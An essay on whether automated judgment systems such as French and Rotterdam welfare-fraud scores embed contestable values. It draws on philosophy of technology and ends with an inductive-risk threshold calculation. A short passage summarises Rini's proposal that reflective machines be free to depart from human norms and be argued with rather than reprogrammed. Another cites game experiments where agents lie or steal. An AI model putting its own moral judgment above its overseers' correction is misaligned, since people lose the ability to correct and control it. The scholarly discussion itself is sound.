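# Hidden Values in Automated Judgment and Whether People Can Contest Them

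## What automated judgment is and where values can enter it

Automated judgment is the use of software to produce a verdict, score or ranking of people, their work or other machines. Schools use it to mark essays, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, hospitals to rank patients, social media companies to filter posts, and AI developers to grade one language model's answers with another. Any technology that does this is an *evaluation system*, whether or not it uses machine learning. The Dutch agency that pays student grants picked students for checks with a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reproduces the formula, which multiplied a factor for the type of education by the sum of two factors based on the student's age and distance from the parental home. The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest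 levels of vocational education and 1.0 for higher professional education.

Critics claim that evaluation systems are *value-laden*, meaning that they contain or depend on a normative commitment (a position, stated or not, on what is good, fair, important or deserved). They also claim that the people who rely on or receive the verdicts cannot contest those commitments. *Contestability* is the practical ability to challenge a verdict, or the standard behind it, and have it changed. The *standard* is the rule or measure the system uses to distinguish better from worse.

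Whether an automated judgment contains values is a separate question from whether people can contest it. Suppose a benefits agency announces that its program looks for overpayments above a certain sum, hears objections from claimants, and changes the sum when they make a good case. That program contains values, and people can contest them. Now suppose a payment system freezes a benefit whenever the account number on a claim differs from the number on file, and no office takes complaints. Hardly anyone disputes that the numbers should match, yet a claimant who mistyped one digit has no way to challenge the freeze. Even this system is not quite free of values, because somebody chose to freeze the money rather than pay while staff sort out the mismatch, but it is about as close as practice comes. Strictly speaking, the claimant is barred from contesting the verdict rather than the values, since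 nobody can be barred from contesting values that are not there. So showing that a score embodies a policy does not settle whether anyone can appeal against it, and a broken appeals office is no proof that the score was unjust.

### Building a program that screens welfare claims

Programs that screen welfare claims for fraud show where values can enter automated judgment, and two of them are unusually well documented. The French family benefits agency, CNAF, whose local offices pay 13.8 million households a month, described its current risk score in *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The city of Rotterdam, which scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021, gave its model to journalists. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed it in detail in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

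The builder must first decide what the program should look for, and fraud is only one option. Nearly all of CNAF's checks look for errors in what households declare, whatever the motive, and 7 per cent of the checks triggered by its score in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. Some errors leave households with too much money and others with too little, but CNAF aims the score only at overpayments. According to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, members asked about this asymmetry, and the agency answered that claimants and local offices correct 90 per cent of underpayments over time but only 40 per cent of overpayments. These rates are relevant, but they justify the agency's choice only if investigators should go where the most uncorrected errors lie rather than, say, to the households that a missing payment hurts most. CNAF can fairly reply that it runs separate campaigns to reach people who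 are not claiming what they could, and that a quarter of the money its checks correct goes to claimants, but choosing whom the score should look for still requires a judgment about whose losses matter.

No file records in advance whether a household is being wrongly paid in a way that matters, so the builder needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the builder cares about. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct such targets, notes that they must build them from readily available outcomes. CNAF's proxy is an overpayment of at least 600 euros that has run for at least six months. The six-month minimum is meant to spare households whose errors would have resolved without a check. Setting the minimum amount requires a value judgment about how small a debt justifies an investigation. The agency considered alternatives but kept the 600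 euros from its 2018 model. It acknowledged that inflation had reduced the real value of that sum, so the threshold now covers more households, 18 per cent of those in its sample.

Values can also enter through the training data and the labels that mark past cases as examples of what to find. CNAF trained its score on 12,000 files that its offices had drawn at random and checked. Rotterdam used data on people the city had already investigated, some chosen at random, others after anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half of the people in that data were labelled with "illegality", compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. Rotterdam's program thus learned from earlier decisions about whom to suspect.

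Choosing the inputs also means deciding which facts an agency may hold against a person. Rotterdam used 315 variables, including caseworkers' remarks on recipients' appearance. CNAF dropped sex and address because no benefit rule depends on them, and kept the ages of children because some rules do. The rules for foreign nationals differ and can themselves lead to overpayments, so nationality might have improved CNAF's predictions, but the agency dropped it anyway.

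Training adjusts the program until its predictions fit the labels, and the builder chooses the kind of model and decides what counts as a good fit. CNAF chose logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted characteristics and turns the total into a probability, partly so that people could read it. Rotterdam used 500 small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the trees before it, which makes it much harder to follow how the model produced any one score. Choosing between such models involves deciding how much accuracy, if any, to give up for a readable score. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) counts preferences about what makes a good model, rather than a good society, as values too, and argues that these "cognitive values" deeply shape machine-learning systems.

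A score has no effect until someone sets a *threshold*, the point at which the verdict changes. Rotterdam referred people with scores in the top tenth, and investigated about 1,000 a year. When a cut-off is based on rank, somebody always lands above it, even in a year when every score is low. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call setting a threshold an ethical decision, because it determines how many wrongful suspicions the agency will accept in order to catch genuine cases.

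Last, somebody decides how to present the verdict, including how much doubt to show and to whom. CNAF's software lists files for its controllers in descending order of score, and most of the files they check come from the top 5 per cent. Controllers might approach a file differently if the display also gave the odds that the household owes nothing. The consequences were more serious in Michigan. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes MiDAS, a system the state introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment insurance fraud, whose automatic notices led people to admit to fraud without meaning to.

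The same sequence occurs outside welfare. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) traces it in safety tests of AI models, where somebody decides which harm to measure, which task represents it and what result is safe enough. Early choices are also hard to undo. One developer interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) said that a team cannot simply redo its work with different initial assumptions if the results prove sensitive to them.

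### Evaluator, operator, subject and user

The *evaluator* is the person or body that chooses the standard. In France this is CNAF, and in Rotterdam it is the city, which built its model with the consultancy Accenture. The *operator* works with the output, like the controller who opens the next file on the list. The *subject* is the person the verdict is about. A *user* is anyone who relies on a verdict without having set the standard, including the controller and a claimant who accepts a letter as settling what she owes. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) has a finer division into six roles, including the people whose records trained the system and the examiners who audit it.

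One person can hold more than one role. Rotterdam's caseworkers, for example, made assessments that fed the score, so they helped make the verdicts their colleagues acted on. The roles matter because "users cannot contest the values" means different things for different people. A controller may be able to set a file aside but cannot change the 600 euros. A claimant can do neither, and Braun and colleagues report that few of those investigated in Rotterdam realised a score existed.

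### Value choices, errors and bias

Complaints about evaluation systems usually allege bias, but the word covers too much. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, applies it to outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" along lines such as race or gender, which puts inaccuracy and injustice under one label. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, prefer an older, more neutral sense, deviation from a standard. Statistical bias is then deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population, and moral bias is deviation from a moral norm. When they wrote, women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers. That deviates from the general population, but whether it is also a moral wrong depends on further facts and norms. A developer can introduce statistical bias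 to avoid moral bias, for example by training a program that allocates health care on data that reflect a fairer distribution than the present one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recommends that anyone who alleges bias name the standard and explain why departing from it is bad in the case at hand.

A plain error is a failure by the evaluator's own standard. Over two years MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, and an audit found 93 per cent of the accusations wrong. Gilman traces part of this to incomplete data and faulty calculations, which people can object to without agreeing on what is just. Statistical bias is a systematic skew. People under 27 were about 7 per cent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients but only 0.4 per cent of the training data (52 people), although age had more weight in the score than any other variable. Better sampling would help with that. A value choice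 is one that people can still dispute when the data are complete and the calculations are correct, such as setting a floor of 600 euros rather than 2,000.

It is not always clear whether a real case involves an error or a value choice. MiDAS also failed to distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. That looks like an error, since welfare fraud generally means intentional misrepresentation. But if officials thought it tolerable to accuse careless people along with dishonest ones, it was a value choice, and the letters would have looked the same. A French example is even harder to classify. Single-parent families account for 27 per cent of the long, large overpayments but made up 49 per cent of the top 1 per cent of scores in the 2018 model, according to minutes of a working group of CNAF's ethics committee. The gap does not prove a miscalculation. If single parents have somewhat higher odds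 of overpayment, a correct ranking can still concentrate them at the very top, because ranking magnifies modest differences. An accuracy test cannot settle whether an agency may concentrate its checks on them for that reason.

An automated judgment can be value-laden without being faulty. A program can't rank two files without some standard for what is worth checking, and a human caseworker also applies such a standard when choosing which file to open. Philosophers of science debated a similar question about research at length, and *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) quotes the philosopher Brown as saying there is "near consensus" that the ideal of value-free science is untenable. The reasonable objections are narrower and concern the particular value commitment, its concealment, who made it, or the lack of any way to revise it.

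### Three levels of contest

A claimant whom the program has flagged may say that the agency has her rent or a child's date of birth wrong. This is *correcting the facts*, and it doesn't change the program. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) sets such disputes aside as trivial for that reason. They are trivial for the engineer, but a corrected entry may decide the claimant's case, provided she can find out what the agency has on file.

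*Challenging the verdict* means accepting the recorded facts but arguing that the conclusion about the person is still wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues say a verdict can misjudge the person, as when a school punishes a student who did not cheat, or misjudge what the recorded facts warrant, as when a model assigns a probability higher than those facts support. They list evidence that should make a decision maker reconsider by its own principles, such as a second, equally well-supported model that disagrees about the person, or a neglected fact that overrides the rest. Common explanation tools supply neither kind of evidence. The researchers conclude that these tools can at most reveal a mistake somewhere among similar cases.

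Screening adds a difficulty because a household that owes nothing may still have had a high probability of owing something. The agency then chose correctly by its own threshold but was wrong about the household, which learns it was cleared after the visit. Replying to an accusation may not help much either. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, describes claimants' observations as having limited effect on the committees that rule on fraud and penalties.

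*Challenging the standard* means objecting to the overpayment-only target, the 600 euros or the choice of inputs on behalf of everyone they affect. Such an objection calls for a justification. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes justifications, which are normative accounts of why a result should stand, from explanations, which are factual accounts of how it came about. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "contestability" for single decisions and treat disputes about the whole model as matters of justification. This division reflects a real difference in burden, since the individual has to find the error in her own case, while developers and agencies have to show that the model is reliable. Huang and Grote add that ordinary people cannot be expected to check reliability themselves. That seems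 right about error rates but much less so about the 600 euros, which a claimant may be able to judge as well as a statistician.

Huang and Grote use the term "recourse" for advice on how to get a better result next time, which belongs at none of these levels. In their example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have secured an interview. She can act on that only by accepting the standard used to judge her.

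Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes and found that challengers often begin with one bad outcome and move on to the design behind it, while institutions often prefer to settle only that outcome. Arkansas adjusted home-care hours for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut those hours. Gilman makes a similar point about benefit hearings, which she considers vital but inadequate against system-wide harms. In France, the standard itself is in dispute. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) describes a case that the digital rights group and others brought against the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. CNAF published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026.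 Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net's account to the court, the agency was still defending the secrecy of the disputed version.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument and mathematical proof can show that somebody had to choose, but not how a given agency chose. For instance, they can show that screening claims requires some judgment about which mistakes are worse. Audits can show how an agency chose, but only as far as the auditors' access allows. Braun and colleagues had Rotterdam's model but not the labels, so they could show that it flagged women more often than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. With language models that grade text, researchers can vary one feature at a time and measure how the grades change, though a preference found in a test may not matter in use.

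Experiments on whether people can contest a verdict test whether operators and the people being judged notice a bad one and act on it, under conditions the experimenter sets. Court cases show what one legal system let one set of claimants challenge, and they over-represent people who found a lawyer. The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues collected also over-represent cases that drew public attention, so they are better evidence of how institutions respond than of how often a challenge succeeds. Trials that give affected people a say in the standard test most directly whether outsiders can change it, and their results depend on whether the evaluator had to act on what those people decided.

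## The philosophical argument that tools carry values

The claim that a benefits agency's score contains a policy is a recent version of an older claim about technology in general. The best-known form of that claim comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), first published in 1980. By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He admitted that it sounds odd to look for politics in steel and plastic. He agreed with critics who ask who wanted a machine, but objected that many of them stop there, as though the answer explained everything worth knowing about the design.

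### Two ways an artifact can be political

A design choice sometimes settles a dispute in a community, whether or not anyone admits there was one. Winner's famous example is the roughly two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner writes that Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, ordered them built low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's prized public park, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not get there by the same roads. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

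Winner's other examples are cited less often. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed molding machines in his Chicago reaper factory for an estimated $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher price, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had helped him destroy the skilled molders' union. The mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s, saved growers five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university answered that their reasoning would rule out all research with any practical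 use. Winner accepts that nobody plotted against the small growers, and blames decades of agricultural research that tended to favor large agribusiness.

Winner also considers a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular social order however people design them. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that workers in a cotton mill would have to keep hours set by the steam engine even after a revolution. Winner distinguishes this from the weaker claim that a technology fits well with some social arrangement, as advocates of solar power say it does with local democracy. He accepts the strong claim for the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government. He leaves the question open for railways and factories, and warns that appeals to practical necessity tend to crowd out other moral reasons.

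Evaluation systems are mostly more like the harvester than the bomb. A score does need records in a common format and an office entitled to act on it, so it suits central administration. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) mentions a broader suggestion, that AI's need for data and computing power favors centralized government, and also cites a contrary view. But little else about scoring looks necessary in Engels's sense. Secrecy does not, for example, since CNAF published the source code of its new model. When an agency says it cannot reveal or change its standard, it is claiming practical necessity, and someone should check whether the claim is true.

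### If the bridge story is wrong

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) reexamined the story of Moses's bridges and concluded that it is counterfactual. The evidence for Moses's motive consists of two conversations that Caro reports. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who recalled noticing a low bridge, measuring eleven feet at the curb of the next one with a yardstick, and inferring the motive. Joerges found no earlier source for that motive.

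The circumstances also fit the story badly. American parkways generally barred buses and trucks, under a rule that went back to nineteenth-century carriage drives, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Joerges found one apparent exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for little gain. People could also reach the sea without the parkways. Long Island had a railway from 1877 and a dense network of ordinary roads, and Moses later built an expressway alongside. Jones Beach stayed white anyway, which suggests that something other than bridge heights kept Black families away.

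None of this clears Moses, whom Joerges calls a "structural racist", like practically everyone in his social class. Moses also vetoed a rail branch to Jones Beach, though Joerges thinks his motive for that is open to dispute too.

Winner's argument loses its most vivid example, and with it the idea that an observer can infer a designer's purpose from the finished object. Much of the argument survives, because the harvester example never depended on anyone's purpose. Neither did his example of American buses, buildings and sidewalks that shut out disabled people, which he attributed to long neglect rather than malice. He had offered the deliberate cases because they are the easiest to grasp, and conceded that they sound "almost conspiratorial". A modest version of the bridge story may also survive. Officials can repeal a ban on buses at one meeting, but raising two hundred bridges would take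 far longer. If the overpasses entrenched an existing rule, they mattered politically whatever Moses intended.

Joerges goes further, arguing that the power of built things lies in their authorization, meaning who owns them and who may legitimately use them, and only rarely and trivially in their shape. That seems wrong about a staircase that blocks a wheelchair, but it fits scores rather well. CNAF's scores matter because the agency can act on them, whereas running the same program on a hobbyist's laptop would not lead to an investigation. So understanding what a scoring system does to people requires studying the rules for using it as well as the code. It may not require knowing the designer's motives, which are harder to establish.

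### From bridges to software

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined the question for software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others, which excludes random errors and fair systematic differences. They then sort bias by its source.

*Preexisting bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system, and it can enter without the designer noticing. Rotterdam's training data, which reflected whom the city had already chosen to investigate, would be an example. *Technical bias* comes from the tool's limits, or from forcing human affairs into a form that a computer can process. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's example, a database for matching organ donors with patients gives the people on the first screen an advantage over those on later screens. *Emergent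 bias* appears only in use, when the world changes or the system reaches people its designers did not expect. The program that assigned American medical graduates to hospitals dated from the 1950s, when few married couples were looking for places together. As more women entered medicine, the program put such couples at a disadvantage.

The scheme is useful because different kinds of bias need different remedies. A team can look for preexisting bias in its data before launch, but it can find emergent bias only by continuing to monitor the system after launch. But the scheme can't be used to decide whether a given difference is unfair. The definition takes that as settled, whereas the neutral sense of bias that Danks and London prefer leaves it open.

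In *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2016), Brent Mittelstadt and four co-authors reviewed the later literature and grouped the concerns they found under six headings. Three are about evidence: an algorithm's conclusion may rest on correlations that are only probable (*inconclusive evidence*), people may be unable to see how the data led to it (*inscrutable evidence*), or the data may be poor (*misguided evidence*). Two are about effects: an action can be discriminatory even when the evidence behind it is sound (*unfair outcomes*), and algorithms can change how people understand and organize the world, for instance by sorting them into groups nobody had thought of before (*transformative effects*). The last is *traceability*, the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm and who should be held responsible. Michigan's MiDAS raises several of these concerns, with its incomplete data, faulty calculations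 and automatic notices.

Their argument that algorithms are value-laden does not depend on the six headings. Developers specify an algorithm's operating parameters and users configure them, both with desired outcomes in mind, and those outcomes favor some values and interests over others. This convincingly explains how values get into algorithms. But in this account only people do the valuing, so someone who thinks technology itself is neutral could accept all of it.

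### The case for neutrality

According to the *value-neutrality thesis*, technology is neither good nor bad, and only people and their uses of it can be. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended the thesis most thoroughly, and Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs his case before attacking it. Pitt understands a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Bridges have no values in this sense because they can't endorse anything. A blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses gives the height of the arch and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and Pitt sees no principled way to attribute one to prejudice and the other to engineering.

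He also asks whose values an object is supposed to contain. A university president may see prestige in a football stadium, while a player sees a step toward a professional career. An object's effects don't settle the question either, because they can be contrary to what its designer intended. If bus makers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower, cheaper buses, the bridges would not have kept anyone from the beach.

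Pitt grants that engineers weigh cost against safety when they decide how much evidence is enough, which is the problem of inductive risk. But he argues that every human decision is value-laden in that sense, so it is trivial to say it of technology. He also makes the moral point that people who blame the gun make excuses for whoever fired it.

The view that tools are neutral is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Its defenders can accept everything that Winner reports about the harvester, or that auditors report about a welfare score, and restate it as a claim about people. They can say that researchers served large growers and that officials decided to look for overpayments. The restatement also has a practical advantage, because it makes clear who can answer for the choice. Talking about values in technology is useful only if it captures something that the restatement leaves out.

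### Function, cost and durability

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, look for the source of an artifact's values in its function. A knife's function is to cut, and whether the cutting serves a meal or a murder depends on who is holding it. But a sea dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which one can hardly describe without mentioning safety. On their account, an artifact embodies a value if engineers designed it for that value and if, because of the design, using it tends to promote the value. A leaking dike fails the second condition. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. By this test, CNAF's score is more like the dike, since no one can state what it was built to do without saying that overpayments are worth finding.

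The requirement of intention stops critics from reading a value into every accident, but it excludes much of what worries them. Miller describes color film that captured light skin well and dark skin poorly, and a standard calibration card that showed a white woman. The makers probably never intended to produce bad pictures of Black people. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, bases his rival account on what an artifact enables people to do. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, count him among the critics who think a design can carry a value nobody intended. The disagreement matters for audits. If Rotterdam never meant its model to flag women more often than men, Kroes and van de Poel would have to call the pattern a side effect, whereas Klenk could treat it as part of what the model embodies.

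The values a designer intends may differ from those the design embodies and those people realize in practice. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness (2025)*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, reports a significant gap between them. Explanations, for example, are meant to help people judge whether an AI system deserves trust, but they can also foster unearned trust. A developer's published principles are therefore weak evidence of the values its system embodies, as is a single bad outcome.

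David Morrow argues against neutrality without making any claim about what objects contain. John Danaher sets out the argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Morrow first gives neutrality a testable meaning. A neutral technology can have bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or when decent users act in ignorance. He then looks for harm caused by decent people who know what they are doing. Technology makes some actions easier, so people do them more often. A fast train that cuts an evening on Broadway from nine hours to five may draw a theatergoer away from her local theater. Industrial trawlers make it easy for each fisherman to take a little too much, until the stock collapses, even though none of them has vicious preferences.

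Danaher is only partly persuaded. He thinks a fisherman who knows that the stock is collapsing and keeps fishing deserves some blame, which puts the fault back on a person. He also points out that making actions easier can do good, as when better monitoring helps people enforce agreements.

Morrow's argument applies fairly well to automated judgment, which makes it easy to suspect people. Michigan's staff would probably have made fewer false accusations of fraud than MiDAS did if someone had had to read each file and sign each letter. The French controller who opens the next file on the list does nothing blameworthy either, but if every controller does the same, the checks fall heavily on single parents. Danaher's objection is weaker here than in the fisherman's case, because a controller working through one file at a time may never see the overall pattern.

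Miller begins his own reply to Pitt by defining a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This leaves open whether an object can carry a value, while Pitt's definition nearly rules that out in advance. Miller then argues that values can be present without being noticed, and may work better that way. Few passers-by ask why a city bench has bars between the seats, but the bars stop homeless people from lying down. Those who do ask can often find the value by reading design documents or looking for the reason behind a feature.

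Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. Moses's bridges may not pass this test, even though Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's account of them is true. A standing ban on buses and the expense of building higher are the kind of reasons that could justify the bridges' low height. Failing the test would not prove the bridges neutral, since Miller offers it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

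His best answer to the charge of triviality is that artifacts last. A decision built into concrete or code can outlive the people who made it and the attitudes they held. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging much of it up. In 2016 the American nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks. Organizations hesitate to replace old software partly because nobody remembers what every line is for.

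The neutralist's restatement leaves out durability. CNAF's officials chose the 600 euros, but for years afterwards inflation made the standard stricter without anyone deciding that it should, so a history of who decided what would omit that change.

On responsibility, Miller replies that people can excuse themselves by calling tools neutral as well as by saying that tools carry values. Arms dealers, for example, say that they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their task and the apparent moral neutrality of technology. Saying that a score carries a value need not excuse anybody, because it naturally leads people to ask who put the value there.

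### Whether a verdict is harder to call neutral than a bridge

Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that no large-scale technology is neutral, in the sense that each makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. They think AI differs from other technologies because it can respond to its surroundings in so many ways that designers can build a richer set of values into it. It makes sense to ask whether an AI system, unlike a pencil, is compassionate, because the question is about how it would behave across many situations.

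Swoboda and Lauwaert go further and use Pitt's own definition to argue against him. Pitt defines values in terms of preferring some states of affairs and acting to bring them about, which a bridge never does. An artificial agent, a program that pursues a goal without step-by-step human direction, ranks its options and acts on the ranking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with 134 text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. One program had learned only to collect achievements. When the researchers added a second model that scored the immorality of each possible action and made the program less likely to choose the worse ones, the program behaved better in ten categories of misconduct and worse in three (deception, betrayal and trespassing). Telling a language model to behave morally improved its behavior in every category except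 deception, where it became marginally worse.

The experiments show that designers can push a program's choices in a moral direction they have picked. This doesn't establish that the program *has* values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* argues that current AI systems have only "acquired preferences", since all their goals come from designers and users. That may well be right, but it makes little difference to a claimant, because the program still ranks her by the preferences it acquired from an agency.

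A bigger difficulty is that Swoboda and Lauwaert's argument is about agents rather than scores. They exclude systems whose output goes through a person, because they think a person can make up for the machine's lack of moral competence. They also agree with the philosopher James Moor that a cash machine does not embody honesty merely because it reports the correct balance, since it contains no representation of honesty. CNAF's formula looks more like the cash machine, since it has no concept of fairness and no goal.

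The neutralist can reply that a ranking by odds is not a ranking by worth, and that an agency could use the same list to send investigators or to phone families and help them correct their declarations before a debt builds up. This reply partly succeeds, because a bare probability leaves its use open, much as a knife does. But the probability here is that of a large, lasting overpayment, so the agency cannot use the list to search for families it owes money. Controllers also receive not just a probability but an ordered list of files to check, which amounts to a recommendation.

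Pitt's challenge to point to the value on the blueprint can therefore be met here by pointing to the line of code that sets the sum. The 600 euros serves only to set how large a debt is worth pursuing, whereas the height of an arch also helps determine what a bridge costs and how it looks. This difference answers the possible objection that the sum is only one more number. Neutrality is thus harder to defend for a verdict than for a knife or a bridge. This has little to do with intelligence or autonomy, and it would hold equally for a formula as simple as the Dutch student-grant one.

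Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that the algorithms that select social media posts have politics in a different and less determinate way than Moses's bridges did. The bridges could have politics in Winner's sense because they stayed fixed, but the algorithms constantly readjust to their users, leaving no stable object in which to find a political arrangement. This argument fits a TikTok feed better than a welfare score, which stays fixed between versions. Even a feed usually has a more lasting target that somebody chose, such as keeping people watching. Still, constant readjustment makes a feed harder to contest, because the ranking a user objects to may be gone by the time anyone looks into it.

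### Whose morality a deciding machine should have

In her essay *Raising good robots*, which Aeon published in April 2017, the philosopher Regina Rini asks whose moral standards should guide future machines that can reflect on morality and explain their choices. She does not discuss scoring systems or claim that they hide values from the public.

Rini considers two traditions. On the Celestial view, which she finds in Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, morality applies to every rational being, so robots should do what is right even where humans fall short. A driverless car might then drown its owner's two children to avoid killing three strangers. Rini objects that people could not tell a machine that had surpassed them morally from one that had gone wrong, and would almost certainly switch it off. On the Organic view, which runs from Aristotle to Bernard Williams, morality comes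 from a creature's own nature. People might try to give robots a humanlike nature and train them to share human judgments. But a robot able to reflect would one day notice that it is not human and ask why its makers had formed it this way, and the honest answer would be that it suited them. Rini compares this to oppressed groups discovering that a supposedly universal truth has served the powerful.

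Rini proposes that people treat such machines as parents treat adolescents. The machines will start with many human norms, because people will not allow anything else, but they should be free to move away from them as long as they can give intelligible reasons. A reason is intelligible if a person can see how it might motivate someone, even without agreeing with it. People should argue with the machines rather than reprogram them, and step in only against obvious and immediate harm. Rini worries that people will impose their own morality too firmly. *Acceptable Misalignment (2026)* likewise says there is no guarantee that artificial moral agents would share human values, and notes that many researchers prefer to encode a set of values instead.

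Rini's manuscript *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* deals more closely with present systems. In its abstract on PhilArchive, she observes that language models learned from human conversation and will in turn train people. She explores the concern that talking to chatbots may affect people's capacity to deliberate and to hold themselves accountable.

Rini's demand for intelligible reasons does not apply directly to a formula like CNAF's, because a formula cannot argue with anyone. A claimant who wants reasons for the formula's threshold will have to get them from the officials who chose it.

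## Why classifying people requires value judgments

People consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers of science have argued about this point since the late 1940s, mostly with drugs, vaccines and chemicals in mind, and Joseph Pitt dismissed it as trivial. The arguments apply to any system that sorts people into categories, and in such systems it is possible to calculate how much the choice of evidence standard matters.

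### Rudner's argument from the risk of error

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) wanted to find a value judgment inside the scientific method itself. He began by setting aside the usual reasons for saying that science involves values, which are that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have personal preferences. An opponent can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps personal preferences out of it.

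He argues that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, "in the typically ethical sense", a mistake would be. Accepting a hypothesis therefore requires a value judgment.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, both of which a factory might test on a sample. Most people would demand much more evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Statisticians make a similar choice when they pick a significance level, which limits how often they will report an effect that isn't there. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels, such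 as 5 per cent. The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the problem *inductive risk*, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner believed that scientists who ignore these value judgments still make them, but haphazardly, and that objectivity requires stating them precisely. He left the study of what scientists actually think to sociology and psychology, and wondered whether the physicists of the Manhattan Project had ever consciously asked how sure they should be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

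### How the costs of error set a threshold

Suppose a program estimates that a welfare claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent, and the agency must either flag the claim or let it through. Flagging an honest claim is a false positive, and letting a fraudulent claim through is a false negative. Let C_FP and C_FN measure how bad the agency considers each mistake overall, counting distress as well as money, and assume that both measures are zero for correct decisions.

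Flagging the claim is a mistake only if the claim is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The agency should flag the claim when flagging has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

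p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

To set the threshold, the agency has to decide only how much worse one mistake is than the other. It does not have to put a price in euros on a false accusation. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2.

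The program might give 100 out of 1,000 claims a fraud probability of 0.9, 200 a probability of 0.6, 300 a probability of 0.3, and 400 a probability of 0.05. If these probabilities are accurate, the four groups contain 90, 120, 90, and 20 fraudulent claims, for a total of 320 fraudulent claims and 680 honest ones.

| Threshold | Relative cost that justifies it | Claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Frauds missed |
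|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A false alarm is four times as bad as a miss | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| 0.5 | Both mistakes are equally bad | 300 | 90 | 110 |
| 0.2 | A miss is four times as bad as a false alarm | 600 | 300 | 20 |

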